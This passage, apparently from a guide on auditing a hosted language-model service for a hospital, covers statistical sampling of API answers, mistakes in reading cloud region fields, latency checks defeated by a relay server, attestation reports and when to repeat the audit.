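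Better statistics can't make up for too few requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that sends each of 100 prompts once to the platform and 100 times to a trusted copy of the model. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, there is a 45% chance that none of the platform's 100 answers is affected.

Both formulas also assume that requests are independent, and sticky routing breaks that assumption. Suppose 0.8% of sessions go to a faulty server and every request in a session stays on the same server. An auditor who sends 373 requests in one session has in effect made one check, with a 0.8% chance of finding the fault. Ten sessions of 37 requests raise the chance to about 8%, and reaching 95% takes 373 separate sessions. The seller should therefore score at most one answer from each session and spread the sample over different accounts and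 hours.

### Two wrong conclusions

The seller also has a Claude model on Bedrock check each summary, using AWS's European list of regions. The log field `inferenceRegion` records the region that ran the model, and in 612 entries it is eu-central-2, which is in Zurich, outside the EU. The seller had set up a backup program there, and requests that start in Zurich can also run there. An auditor whose script accepts any code that begins with "eu-" would pass every entry and wrongly conclude that all the checking took place in the EU.

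The auditor misread an accurate field, and AWS's own description could have reinforced the mistake. AWS's *Unlocking AI flexibility in Switzerland* includes a sample response in which the one-line description of a European profile names six regions, all in the EU, but the full list below it has a seventh, Zurich. The auditor would notice the error by listing every region code in the log with its country.

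A network address can mislead in the same way. InfoQ quotes a practitioner who says that Claude on Microsoft Foundry has a deployment in Sweden, but that its type is global, so the model can run anywhere. Another practitioner says a big Dutch bank doesn't allow the service for this reason.

Suppose that after the stop on 14 May, the Dutch zone has no H100 free. An engineer starts the model in Iowa and leaves a small server in the Netherlands to forward requests. If the auditor tests the delay with ordinary network messages without a secret, the small server replies in 1.1 milliseconds and passes, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the model never left the EU.

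The secret would expose the move, because the Dutch server doesn't have it and a reply from Iowa would arrive too late. A new signed report would too, since Google's registry would list the processor in a US region. Answers would also start at least 72 milliseconds later, because Iowa is about 7,200 km away, but the delay is weaker evidence.

### When to repeat the audit

A restart is the most frequent reason to repeat part of the audit. The auditor needs to repeat only the signed reports and the delay test, which software can do before the hospital sends another record. Google Cloud warns that data on a GPU machine's local disks is unrecoverable after a maintenance stop, so the seller has to keep the audit records elsewhere. Some other confidential machines can run on dedicated servers, where the default policy restarts the machine on a different server, but a customer can choose Google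 Cloud's "Restart in place" policy to return it to the same one.

The auditor should recheck the location claim whenever the region list or the provider's wording changes. In the summary at the top of its guide to Foundry, Microsoft once promised processing in the deployment region, but in a later version quoted by Timewell it promises only processing in the wider geography. A customer who changed nothing could have ended up with a weaker promise. The auditor should save a dated copy of every page the audit relies on and compare it with the current version each month.

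If the chip changes, the seller has to repeat the hardware checks and set new limits for the answer tests, because a new chip rounds differently. On Bedrock, a new version number for the billing units is a reason to ask AWS whether the hardware has changed. An expired audit report only needs to be replaced, but until then the claims that depend on it are merely promised. Google's physical security for the rented machine has been merely promised since 31 March.

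### When a claim stays unproven

The managed copy doesn't meet the contract as written, because nobody can show that it runs on H100s. The hospital and the seller have four choices.

They can narrow the claim by removing the H100 from the contract. The hospital would lose little, because the chip has little effect on patients' privacy and the seller can test the quality of the summaries directly.

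A written statement from AWS would raise the chip claim from unknown to only promised. A signed hardware report would be stronger evidence, but the managed endpoint doesn't offer one at any price.

They can move all the hospital's work to the rented machine, but then they may be unable to replace it after a stop, because Google Cloud doesn't let customers reserve confidential H100 machines. It doesn't let them join several into a cluster either, so the model has to fit on one GPU. The only other zones with these machines are in the United States, so if the Dutch zone ran out, the seller would have to break its promise about the chip or the EU, or stop the service. Google Cloud also offers confidential machines with another NVIDIA chip, the RTX PRO 6000, in Finland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy and Germany. If the seller had already removed the H100 from the contract, it could switch to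 those, though the auditor would have to adapt the signed-report checks to their AMD processors.

The hospital can instead accept the risk. That decision belongs to the hospital, not to the seller or the auditor, because its patients would bear the harm. The hospital should record who accepted the risk, for which data and until what date.

The hospital removes the chip from the contract and accepts AWS's word on location for routine records until the next audit. It requires the rented machine for psychiatric and HIV records. If that machine stops, the hospital holds those records back until another machine in the EU has passed the checks.
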